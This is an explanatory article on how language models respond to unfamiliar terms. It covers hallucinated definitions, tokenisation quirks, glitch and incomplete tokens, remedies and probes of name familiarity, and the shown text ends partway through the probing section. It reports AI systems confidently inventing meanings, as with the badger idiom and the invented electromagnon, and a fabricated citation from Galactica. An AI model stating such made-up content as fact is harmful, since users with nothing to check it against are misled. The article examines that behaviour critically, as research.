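# How language models handle unfamiliar terms: hallucination, measurement and remedies

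## What happens when a model meets a term it does not know

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and write the summaries above many search results. Most of what a model can produce about the world comes from the enormous body of text that developers train it on before release. Unfamiliar terms are words, names and phrases that appear rarely or never in that text. When a user asks about one, the model can reply that it does not recognise the term, work out a likely meaning, look the term up, or make up an answer. Made-up answers are usually called hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported content that a model states as fact.

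### The badger idiom

In April 2025 people found that they could make Google Search hallucinate by typing a made-up saying followed by the word "meaning". AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes at the top of the results page, would then explain the supposed idiom. In the best-known example, Bluesky user Greg Jenner asked about "you can't lick a badger twice", and the overview said it meant that you can't trick someone a second time. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reports equally confident explanations for newly invented phrases, on a page that also said Search had found no results for the exact wording.

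The badger answer is a reasonable reading of the words, and someone who heard the phrase in a pub might well guess the same. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, Gemini went wrong by treating the question as one about an established phrase. The question contained a false presupposition, meaning something untrue that a question takes for granted, and the overview relied on it. The same interpretation would have been mostly fine if the overview had noted that the phrase did not seem to be a real idiom.

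In response, a Google spokesperson told Android Authority that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and sometimes also show an overview. Google called searches with little relevant material "data voids", described them as a problem for every search engine, and said it had rolled out changes to stop some overviews from appearing in those cases. It also said the feature's accuracy was on a par with that of its other search features.

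A lack of web pages explains why the overview had no sources to draw on, but not why it presented a guess as an established meaning. Accuracy across all searches is also a poor measure of accuracy on made-up phrases, which are presumably a tiny share of them.

Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reported in October 2026 that Google still often shows an AI Overview when Search cannot match a query to specific pages, or when the query looks like a typing error. In some cases, the overview now suggests that the user may have made a typo or hit random keys, which is a much better reply to gibberish than a definition. These cases don't establish how the feature would treat a well-formed fake proverb, which looks nothing like random keys.

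### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often pieces of words, so even a brand-new word arrives as a string of familiar fragments. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the computation again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds.

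The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens always add up to one, however little its training data contained on the subject. The model therefore always produces some token, and it has no blank output to indicate missing information. It can decline to answer only by generating a refusal, and whether it does so depends on how probable the words of a refusal are compared with words that would begin an explanation.

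Suppose (the figures are invented) that after the badger question, the token that opens an explanation has a probability of 90% and the token that opens "I don't recognise this phrase" has 10%. A system that picks tokens at random according to these probabilities will decline about one time in ten, while a system that always picks the most probable token will never decline.

The first few words of an answer also matter more than the later ones, because each new token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. Once the model has written "This idiom means", an explanation is by far the most likely continuation. The model can still abandon that explanation, and systems that write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer have more room to do so, but the model generates the reversal in the same way, one token at a time.

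The probabilities come from two phases of training. In the first, developers produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. At each position in the training text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure computes a penalty from the token that actually came next:

$$\text{penalty} = -\ln P(\text{actual next token})$$

The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce such penalties, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens.

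That formula does not include truth, so a sentence from a medical textbook and a sentence from a fantasy novel about an imaginary plague count in exactly the same way. Base training still teaches a model many facts, because knowing facts makes factual text easier to predict. But it also teaches the form of a definition, which is far more common than any particular definition. Glossaries, dictionaries, encyclopedias and phrase books nearly always follow a term with an explanation, and hardly ever with a remark that someone made the term up. So a model that has learned nothing about a term has still learned a lot about how such explanations usually go.

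That probably accounts for the badger answer. The query is worded like thousands of real questions about idioms. "Twice" and "you can't" fit several sayings about not repeating an experience, and "fool me once" is similar. This is a guess about one output, but it would explain why the answer was sensible even though it had no basis.

Post-training, the second phase, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations. People or automated graders then score its answers, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In this phase a model can learn to write that it does not recognise a term, or to guess if the scoring favours guesses.

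A grader may well check facts during post-training, but when a user later asks about something else, only the grading's effect on the model's probabilities remains.

The model never checks a term against a list of things that exist. Its weights do hold traces of which names are familiar, and these can make it more likely to decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar. But familiarity is an unreliable sign of existence, because the training data may omit a real village and mention a fictional wizard many times. Adding a search engine gives the model extra documents, which can help a great deal, but the model still generates its answer token by token.

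### Four kinds of unfamiliar term

What a good answer looks like depends on why the term is unfamiliar.

An unfamiliar term may be invented, a plausible word or name that refers to nothing. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT explained the phenomenon and supplied plausible-looking citations. It should have responded that it did not recognise the phenomenon and that the name might not refer to anything real. It could also have offered a guess based on the parts of the name, as long as it labelled the guess as one.

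A rare term is real but appears only a few times in the training data. An example is a beetle species whose Latin name occurs in one monograph and a museum catalogue. The model may have learned only that it is a beetle. It should give that fact, state that it has no further information, and look up the rest if it can. It should not call the beetle fictitious or fill in a habitat and diet from what is typical of beetles.

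Other unfamiliar terms came into use after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. These are one kind of neologism, a recently coined word or an old word with a new sense. For example, Google launched "AI Overviews" under that name in May 2024, so a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023 would have learned nothing about it. Such a model should search for the term or, if it has no search tool, reply that the name may be newer than its training data. It could add that the name suggests some kind of AI-written summary, which would be correct, though the model couldn't confirm it.

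Finally, a term may be private. Suppose a company's staff use "blue freeze" for the week before each product launch, when nobody may change the billing system. No public text defines the phrase, so more training data or a web search won't help. Any written definition is in the company's own documents. If the user has supplied them, the model should take the meaning from them. Otherwise, it should ask the user.

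A model cannot always tell which of these situations it is in. Invented, new and private terms are all likely to leave no trace in training, and rare ones to leave almost none. A misspelling can look the same. Context helps, since an odd phrase typed into a company's internal assistant is probably jargon, whereas the same phrase in a public search box could be almost anything. But context rarely settles the question, and a failed web search doesn't either, because private and very new terms may also return nothing.

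This is a reason for a model to say "I don't recognise this term", which is true in all of these cases, rather than "this term does not exist". The latter is right only for the invented term, and it misleads a user who is asking about a product released last month or their own employer's procedures. The model can then ask where the user came across the term, which is often the quickest way to find out what kind of term it is.

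Terms built from ordinary words are even harder, because they don't look unfamiliar. Given the term "blue freeze", a model could easily produce a fluent paragraph about a computer locking up with a blue screen. Because the model already has a meaning for the term, though the wrong one, it never reaches the choice between guessing and admitting ignorance.

### Hallucination, abstention and over-abstention

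PsyPost's *Both humans and AI hallucinate but not in the same way* describes hallucination as a failed attempt to predict a suitable response. That usefully corrects the idea that the machine is seeing things, but it blurs the difference between a poor prediction and a false statement. The badger answer was false, but it may have been a good prediction by the standard of base training, since it is the sort of text that follows such a question.

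The words "or unsupported" in the definition also cover statements that are true by luck. If a model has no information about a beetle but correctly guesses that it lives in Peru, a fact-checker would pass the statement. The user still had no good reason to rely on it, and the next such guess will probably be wrong.

Instead of hallucinating, a model can abstain, which means saying that it does not know or that the term may not exist. Over-abstention is abstaining on questions that the model could have answered correctly. A chatbot that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Judging how well a model handles unfamiliar terms therefore requires knowing both how often it hallucinates and how often it over-abstains.

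Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination", arguing that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing when it writes an answer. Confabulation is arguably the closer match, since it describes how a patient with a damaged memory fills the gaps with plausible inventions without intending to deceive. "Hallucination" is still the common term, and the Cambridge Dictionary added its AI sense in 2023.

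In all the cases so far, the user supplied the unfamiliar term. It is a different problem when a model makes up a name on its own. For example, when asked in 2022 to draft a paper, Meta's science model Galactica cited a non-existent article by a real researcher.

### Why a confident tone matters

Kubacka had made up the term "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", but ChatGPT's answer was so convincing that she checked whether she had accidentally typed the name of a real phenomenon. Most people ask about a term because they don't know what it means, so they have little to check the answer against.

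People in conversation often reveal the limits of their knowledge by hesitating or becoming vague, but a model can write just as confidently about a term it does not know. It learned grammar and the style of an encyclopedia entry from all of its training text, but learned about the unfamiliar term from a few passages at most. Readers tend to favour information that is easy to read, a habit that PsyPost lists as fluency bias.

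In an experiment described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State found that a chatbot's conversational style made people more likely to trust misinformation. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more users set aside their usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition and judgement, even when the information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Sundar attributes this to conversational replies seeming tailored to the user's question.

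The study varied how conversational the chatbot was, which is not quite the same as how confident it was, and it dealt with misinformation in general. The effect still seems likely to be at least as strong for unfamiliar terms, because the person asking may not notice even a badly wrong answer.

Liao and Sundar also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical of what a chatbot tells them. But people differ a lot in whether they use such tools, and a confident answer gives them little reason to start. Checking is also harder for an unfamiliar term than for an ordinary factual claim such as a date, where a search will usually turn up the right answer. Users who look up an invented idiom find nothing, and have to decide whether it is fake or just obscure.

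## How tokenisers split new words, where this fails and what helps

A tokeniser is a program that cuts the user's text into tokens before a language model processes it. It splits rare and made-up words into odd pieces. This is sometimes why a model gives a bad answer about such a word, and the fix can be simple. But people blame the tokeniser more often than they should, because the odd splits are easy to see. A better tokeniser would probably not have helped with the badger idiom, which consists entirely of common words.

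### From one "unknown" symbol to pieces of words

Early neural language systems worked from a fixed list of whole words. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) reports that systems such as Word2Vec and GloVe typically replaced any word outside the list with a single "unknown" token. If neither "leeches" nor "ibuprofen" was on the list, "the doctor prescribed leeches" and "the doctor prescribed ibuprofen" became the same sentence. The system could not repeat the missing word or work out a meaning from its parts. These words were out-of-vocabulary in the strict sense, because the system had no symbol for them.

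The unknown token usefully marked exactly where a text contained something outside the vocabulary, so developers could write rules to handle it. Modern tokenisers have dropped the token, which also removed this signal.

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression method. Developers train the tokeniser on a sample of text before they train the model. In its simplest form, the procedure starts from single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats.

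Suppose the sample contains only "sing" five times, "ring" four times, "pin" three times and "singer" twice. The starting vocabulary has seven symbols: s, i, n, g, r, p and e. The pair i+n occurs in all 14 words and n+g in 11, so the tokeniser merges i+n first.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 14 | in | s·in·g, r·in·g, p·in, s·in·g·e·r |
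| 2 | in + g | 11 | ing | s·ing, r·ing, p·in, s·ing·e·r |
| 3 | s + ing | 7 | sing | sing, r·ing, p·in, sing·e·r |
| 4 | r + ing | 4 | ring | sing, ring, p·in, sing·e·r |

After four merges the vocabulary has 11 entries. Real tokenisers make many more merges. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o.

To cut up a new word, the tokeniser breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "spring" was not in the sample, and it goes through these stages:

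s·p·r·i·n·g → s·p·r·in·g → s·p·r·ing → s·p·ring

The merge s+ing does not apply because the "s" is not next to "ing", so the model receives the tokens "s", "p" and "ring". Unlike the old unknown token, these preserve the whole word, and the model can repeat or spell it.

But "ring" is there because it was frequent in the sample, and it has nothing to do with the season or the metal coil. Real tokenisers make similar splits. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "unhappiness", which the tokeniser of the small model Phi-3.5-mini may split into "unh", "app" and "iness", where a person would see "un", "happy" and "ness". Mistral-7B's tokeniser has one token for "Hollywood" but splits "hollywood" into three.

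### Why byte-level tokenisers have a symbol for everything

The toy tokeniser would fail on "bring", because its sample contained no b. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, write that a tokeniser can reject such input, drop the offending part, or substitute some other symbol, which brings back the unknown token. Putting every character into the starting vocabulary would make it very large, since version 16 of the Unicode standard has 154,998 of them.

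Byte-level BPE starts instead from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter and two to four for characters such as é, ж or 能. With all 256 bytes in its starting vocabulary, a tokeniser can split any text, byte by byte if necessary, so strictly speaking it has no out-of-vocabulary words.

Implementations occasionally fall short of this. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenisers, includes three that have no token for some of the 256 bytes, because the training software added only the bytes that occurred in an English-only sample. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found a tokeniser that has no token for the byte F1 and replaces it with the end-of-document marker. UTF-8 uses F1 only for characters that Unicode has not assigned yet, so hardly any users will have noticed.

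A model can have tokens for a word without having learned what the word means. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and its layers then combine the embeddings of neighbouring tokens. The training data contains "photosynthesis" many thousands of times, so the model has learned what its tokens mean together. The model also has embeddings for all the tokens in "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", the phenomenon that Teresa Kubacka made up, but it has learned nothing about the full term. The tokeniser splits both terms without error, and nothing in its output marks the invented one as new.

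The number of pieces is a poor substitute for such a mark. "Blue freeze", the invented example of company jargon, presumably takes two ordinary tokens, while plenty of well-known surnames take three or four. (A model's internal traces of familiar names arise in its layers, after tokenisation.)

The pieces can also help a model guess what a new word means, just as someone who knows "electro" and "magnon" can make a fair guess at "electromagnon". But a model can also use familiar pieces to write a fluent explanation of something that does not exist.

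### Does splitting a word do harm?

Pawar and colleagues tested whether models do worse on inputs with badly split words. They ran four models (Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Llama) on seven datasets, ranging from factual questions about geography to grade-school maths and code generation, for a total of 28 combinations. For every input, they computed a penalty based on the words the tokeniser had split. They then checked whether the inputs a model got wrong had a higher average penalty than those it got right.

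Their most successful penalty depends on context. For a word $w$ that the tokeniser splits into $k$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, it is

$$CP(w) = \frac{c_w}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(1 - P(t_i \mid \text{preceding text})\bigr)$$

where $c_w$ is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. Words that are a single token get no penalty. An input's score can be, for example, the highest penalty of any word in it. With that score, the difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant at the 5% level in 17 of the 28 combinations.

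The simpler measures give reason for caution about this result, though it seems to be decent evidence against splitting. The number of split words and the total number of tokens were each significant in 12 combinations, and the total mostly reflects how long the input is. On the maths problems, the total number of tokens separated right from wrong answers for all four models, while the contextual penalty mostly did not. On the geography questions, the closest of the seven datasets to asking about an unfamiliar name, the contextual penalty was strongly associated with errors for Phi, Mistral and Qwen but not for Llama, whose wrong answers tended to come from questions with fewer split words.

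A more basic problem is that splitting and errors would go together even if splitting did no damage. BPE merges frequent character sequences, so common words stay whole and rare words end up in pieces. The model also learns less about rare words because it sees them less often. This problem especially affects the contextual penalty, which rises when the model assigns low probability to a word's tokens, as it usually does for words it has rarely seen. Pawar and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they describe bad tokenisation as one weak cause among many.

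Avoiding the confound requires keeping the text fixed and changing only how it is split into tokens. This is possible because a vocabulary that contains "cat" as one token usually also contains "c", "at", "a" and "t", so an experimenter can feed the model the same word in pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, using random splits and splits into single characters.

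With random splittings, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When words were split into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, random splitting lowered Qwen's score by one percentage point from 70.0%, Llama's by 9.8 points from 76.6% and OLMo's by 22.2 points from 70.0%. "Largely robust" is therefore a fair description of Qwen and Llama but a generous one of OLMo. However, these experiments split words throughout the prompt in ways the models had never seen in training, which is a much more drastic change than an ordinary tokeniser cutting one rare word into four pieces.

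The unusual splittings helped on a few tasks. Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right, as people write them. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when words were split into single characters. However, Xu and Ma had earlier tested several models with character tokens and found no improvement in letter counting, so that gain is not reliable.

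The robustness develops during post-training. Base models given input split into single characters wrote garbled text such as "I aam glade tio hear", even when they had evidently recognised the question's topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the odd splitting as bad spelling. A base model continues in the same style, whereas an assistant has learned to reply fluently to whatever the user typed.

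Unusual splits do less harm in English than in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Replacing the usual splits with random ones lowered scores by an average of 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell further in languages that the tokeniser already cuts into many small pieces. The main comparison leaves out Tamil, Bengali and several other languages because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters, so there was little room to vary the splits.

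Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *Say Anything but This* that models often fail to recognise that two token sequences can spell the same word, even though they cope well with alternative splittings. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 replacement trials, a noticeable share of the outputs were what they call phantom edits, where the model produced the same word again from different tokens. It might write "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable" although a single token exists. They interpret this as the model mistaking the change of tokens for a real replacement. When they blocked the tokens responsible, phantom edits fell to between 0% and about 5% of outcomes, and most models made more real replacements.

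Few of the phantom edits involved splitting words into more pieces. In Gemma3-4B, the model analysed in detail, only 19.7% used more tokens than the input, while 72.2% swapped one single token for another, typically the versions of a word with and without a space in front. Another possible explanation is that the model simply copied the word, and the brackets in the input affected which version of the token fitted. Blocking those tokens would then produce more real replacements because it made copying harder. Since the words came from ordinary news articles, the test shows little about terms the models didn't know.

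The re-splitting experiments have the same limitation, because they mostly broke up words that the models had already learned. They do show that splitting a word into pieces is not much of an obstacle in itself, at least for good models in English. If a model invents a meaning for a word split into four pieces, the more likely cause is that it learned nothing about the word.

### Tokens that the model hardly learned

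The reverse problem, an under-trained token, does more obvious damage. This is a string that has its own token even though the model hardly ever saw it in training. It can happen because developers often train the tokeniser on one collection of text and the model on another. A string that is frequent in the tokeniser's sample gets a token, but if the model's training data leaves out the pages the string came from, training barely adjusts the token's embedding. The model then receives an input that is close to noise.

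The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string that caused erratic behaviour in GPT models. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) describes such tokens as silent failures that developers seldom identify. In 2024, Land and Bartolo developed a way to find them automatically by looking for embeddings that resemble those of tokens the model never used. In one tokeniser, they traced several long tokens to a single document about variable names in Java, and the token "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to Swiss German dialects, to a file of Wordle solutions.

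GPT-4o shows how this can lead to a false definition. Its vocabulary contained long Chinese phrases that apparently came from gambling and pornography sites. When Yang and colleagues asked the model to explain a promotional phrase that translates as "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day", it instead explained a different expression, a slang term for faking transactions on WeChat. The tokeniser very probably caused this hallucination.

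They also gave GPT-4o 166 Chinese tokens of various lengths and asked for a sentence using each one. In August 2024, only 45% of its sentences contained the phrase. When they split the same phrases into shorter words first, 84% did. GPT-4, which has a different tokeniser, went from 81% to 91%.

Models released since then still have such faults. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. They called it a "glitch token" if the model failed any of the three. By this measure, glitch tokens make up 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary and 19.5% of Mistral-7B's. These figures overstate the problem of unfamiliar terms, since a model can miscount the letters of a word it understands. Miscounting alone accounts for 15% to 29% of the flagged tokens.

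Some of the failures do look like hallucinated definitions, however. Given "fortawesome", a single token for a library of icons, one model described a game about building forts. When a space split the word into ordinary, well-learned tokens ("fort awesome"), the same model described the icon library.

### Pairs of broken characters

Another weakness of byte-level tokenisers is that they can split a character across tokens. The Japanese character ミ takes up three bytes in UTF-8 (E3, 83 and 9F). BPE merges bytes by frequency and ignores character boundaries, so it can create one token that ends in E3 83 and another that begins with 9F. Neither is readable text on its own. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) call these incomplete tokens and count 1,224 of them among the roughly 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.1.

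They suspected that a model learns an incomplete token only alongside its few usual neighbours. To test this, they joined incomplete tokens into pairs that form valid text but almost certainly never occurred in training. An example is サーミ能, which the tokeniser cuts inside the ミ. They kept only pairs that mix writing systems, as those are especially unlikely in real text. To rule out under-trained tokens as the explanation, they discarded the less well-trained half of each vocabulary. This left 71 pairs for Mistral-Nemo and 100 for each of four other models. For every pair, they made a control from two complete tokens that were about as well trained.

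The models received each phrase in four prompts. One asked for an exact repetition, two asked what the phrase meant, and one involved usernames. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it in any of the four. The researchers then repeated the test with the same phrases split differently, so that ミ stayed in one piece (サー, ミ and 能).

| Model | Failures, normal splitting | Failures, control pairs | Failures, same phrases with alternative splitting |
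|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The alternative splitting reduced failures for four of the five models, in two cases almost to nothing. This evidence is stronger because the alternative splitting should have been harder, with more tokens to reproduce in a sequence that the tokeniser never generates. Command-R was the exception. Its vocabulary is about twice the size of the others', but Jang and colleagues could not establish whether that explains the difference.

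They call these failures hallucinations, but they measured models' inability to repeat a phrase. They also saw models confidently explain phrases that probably mean nothing, but could not evaluate this systematically, partly because the phrases cover so many languages and partly because the models made things up even about ordinary terms in less common languages. The phrases are highly artificial, so a user is unlikely to type one by accident, although someone trying to avoid an automated moderator might choose one as a username.

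Later work has mostly looked at the text models produce. Firestone and colleagues proved that any vocabulary with incomplete tokens can generate byte sequences that are not valid text, however good the model is. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a small model trained on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese learns to avoid this. Its general ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but it needed 4.2 billion to complete characters reliably.

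At the end of training, the model was given the first two bytes of a character and had to complete it. With partial credit, it scored 96% for common characters, 95% for rare ones and 87% for characters it had never seen, which also had longer byte sequences and so were harder to complete. When the surrounding sentence required a particular character, the model completed the right one only about 60% of the time. So a model can learn to write valid characters well before it can write the correct ones.

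### Re-splitting the input

The obvious remedy for a bad token is to give the model its pieces instead. Tang and colleagues first tried a crude version of this, deleting the merge rules that create bad tokens. In two models this fixed 37% and 41% of the bad tokens, but it also broke between 6% and 10% of the tokens that had worked, because good tokens often depend on the same merges. Without the faulty token "rastructure", for example, Qwen's tokeniser could no longer build "Infrastructure".

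Their GlitchPatch method replaces faulty tokens without changing the tokeniser. For each one, it searches in advance for the best way to spell the same string with working tokens, and stores the result in a table. When a user's text contains a faulty token, it swaps in the replacement before the text reaches the model. This fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens on average across ten models. By design it changes nothing for text without faulty tokens, and it added less than 0.1% to the average response time. Finer splitting is not automatically better, since spelling every faulty token out in characters or bytes fixed no more than 54%.

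Tang and colleagues also asked five of the models questions about entities whose names contained a faulty token. The remedy raised the share of acceptable answers from 43.7% to 69.3%. Of the results for token-level remedies, this is the closest to evidence of fewer hallucinations, because a model that describes the right icon library is no longer describing a made-up game. However, the language model that judged the answers checked only whether they were factually relevant to the named entity. An answer about the right library with the wrong founder and release date could presumably pass.

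GlitchPatch would also have little effect for a typical user. About 1.9% of the test items in four general benchmarks contained a faulty token. Across all ten models, GlitchPatch made a replacement in 489 of them and changed whether the answer was right in seven. It cannot help with a newly invented word, which has no faulty token to replace.

### Training on varied splittings

A developer can also make the model less dependent on one way of splitting a word. BPE-dropout, a technique from 2020, randomly skips some merges while preparing the training text. The toy tokeniser above would then encode "ring" sometimes as one token, sometimes as "r" and "ing", and sometimes as four letters. The model has to learn that all three versions represent the same word.

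Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on text split in several ways and found that this reduced the losses they had measured. Even training on English alone helped in other languages, and systematically sampling a wide range of splittings worked best overall.

This is evidence that models perform more steadily on maths, reading and multiple-choice questions, but not that they make up less. A large effect on how much they make up would be surprising, because a model that gives the same answer however an invented term is split may well be giving the same made-up answer each time.

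### Adding words to the vocabulary

A hospital that wants a model to handle drug names better could add each name to the vocabulary as a single token. Each new token needs an embedding. Developers often start with the average of the embeddings of the pieces the name was previously split into, then train the model on texts that use the name.

Training the model on a new token matters more than adding the token. Ayoobi and colleagues warn that changing tokens or merge rules without retraining usually disrupts what a model has learned, because its weights have adapted to the old ones. If a drug name appears only a handful of times in the training texts, a developer who adds a token for it risks replacing well-learned pieces with an under-trained token of the kind described above.

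Whole-word tokens certainly make inputs shorter, and so cheaper to process. It is much harder to credit them with better answers, because the extra training texts also teach the model facts about the drugs. A fair test would train a second copy of the model on the same texts with the old splitting, and then compare how often the two make up facts about the added names. None of the tokenisation studies above ran such a test, so evidence of fewer hallucinations is missing here. The approach is also useless for terms that nobody anticipated, which rules out invented terms and most very recent ones. (How well models handle real new words is a separate question, with its own benchmarks.)

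### Models that read bytes

The most radical option is to drop the learned vocabulary and have the model read bytes directly. *Bolmo* (2025) points out that even byte-level models have a tokeniser, UTF-8, with 256 symbols. The model sees the spelling of every word and has no long tokens that it could have failed to learn. However, sequences become at least four times as long on average, and the model spends as much computation on the last letter of "photosynthesis" as on a difficult choice between two words.

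Newer designs avoid this by grouping bytes into chunks inside the model. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer uses a small helper model to predict each next byte, and starts a new chunk wherever the prediction is uncertain. H-Net learns where to put the boundaries together with the rest of the model. An unfamiliar name should be harder to predict, so the Byte Latent Transformer will tend to split it into more chunks and spend more computation on it. That seems sensible, but extra computation on the name can't show what it refers to if the training data didn't contain that information.

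Moon and colleagues note that the Byte Latent Transformer performed comparably to Llama 3 with less computation per answer. But byte-level models have their own faults. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), which describes converting the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model to bytes, reports that working byte by byte made the model about four times as vulnerable to being misled by its own earlier output, and that repetition was a recurring problem. Of the answers from a model called LD3-base, 46% contained a repeated eight-unit sequence, against 6% and 13% for two other models on the same prompts. A stricter count, of loops and whole repeated sentences, gave only 4% to 6%.

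Comparisons between byte-level and ordinary models need some care as well. Researchers often use bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts a text regardless of how many tokens the text contains:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \text{average bits per token}$$

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte, where lower is better, is not neutral between tokenisers, although many papers treat it as neutral. A model that has learned nothing might give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 256 byte tokens, it needs 8 bits per byte. With 131,072 tokens, it needs 17 bits per token, which is only 4.25 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes on average. The larger vocabulary nearly halves the score, even though neither model has learned anything.

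Bits per byte is not a good guide to the quality of trained models either. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network with different tokenisers and found that bits per byte correlated at most weakly with scores on four benchmarks, with coefficients between −0.30 and +0.02. A better figure for a byte-level model therefore doesn't establish that it answers questions better, let alone that it declines them when it should.

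Byte-level models have documented advantages in spelling, tolerance of typing errors and efficiency. There is no evidence that they hallucinate less about unfamiliar terms, and little reason to expect a big improvement. A byte-level model would read every letter of "cycloidal inverted electromagnon" correctly, but it would have learned from the same glossaries as other models that terms come with explanations, so it could still invent one.

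## How a model tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones

A model's layers respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names, although the tokeniser does not mark a term like "cycloidal inverted electromagnon" as unfamiliar. Researchers have located parts of several models that respond mainly to familiar names or mainly to unfamiliar ones. By strengthening these parts, they have made models decline to answer or invent answers. The activity of these parts depends on how familiar the name is, which is not the same as whether the model has learned the fact the user wants.

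### How a model recalls a fact

For every token, each layer of a model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. The list starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds two updates to it:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The update $a^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens through several units called attention heads. The update $m^{\ell}$ comes from the MLP, a block of artificial neurons that works on one token at a time.

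*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". It used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which that model completed correctly.

In the early layers, the model gathers information about the subject in the hidden state of the name's last token, the only token in the name that can draw on all of it. The researchers read this hidden state by converting it into scores for words, as the model does after its final layer. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this information came from the early MLPs. When the researchers switched these off in GPT-2, the share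 of related tokens fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they switched off attention.

The words "is owned by" then influence the hidden state at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next token. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use that state to extract the matching attribute ("Apple") from the enriched name. Blocking attention from the end of the sentence to the name lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

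Geva and colleagues left out wrong answers, so their experiment does not directly show what happens with an unfamiliar name. The first part of the process still seems to work for such names. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found that models build internal representations of names made of several tokens, and can reproduce the names from them, even for names that never occurred in training. But an invented name presumably lacks the attributes. The question still indicates what type of answer should follow, such as a company or a sport, which is enough for the model to produce a plausible guess.

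### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as names marked as familiar or unfamiliar to the model. If the probe then classifies new examples correctly, the hidden state contains information that predicts the label, though the model may not use it.

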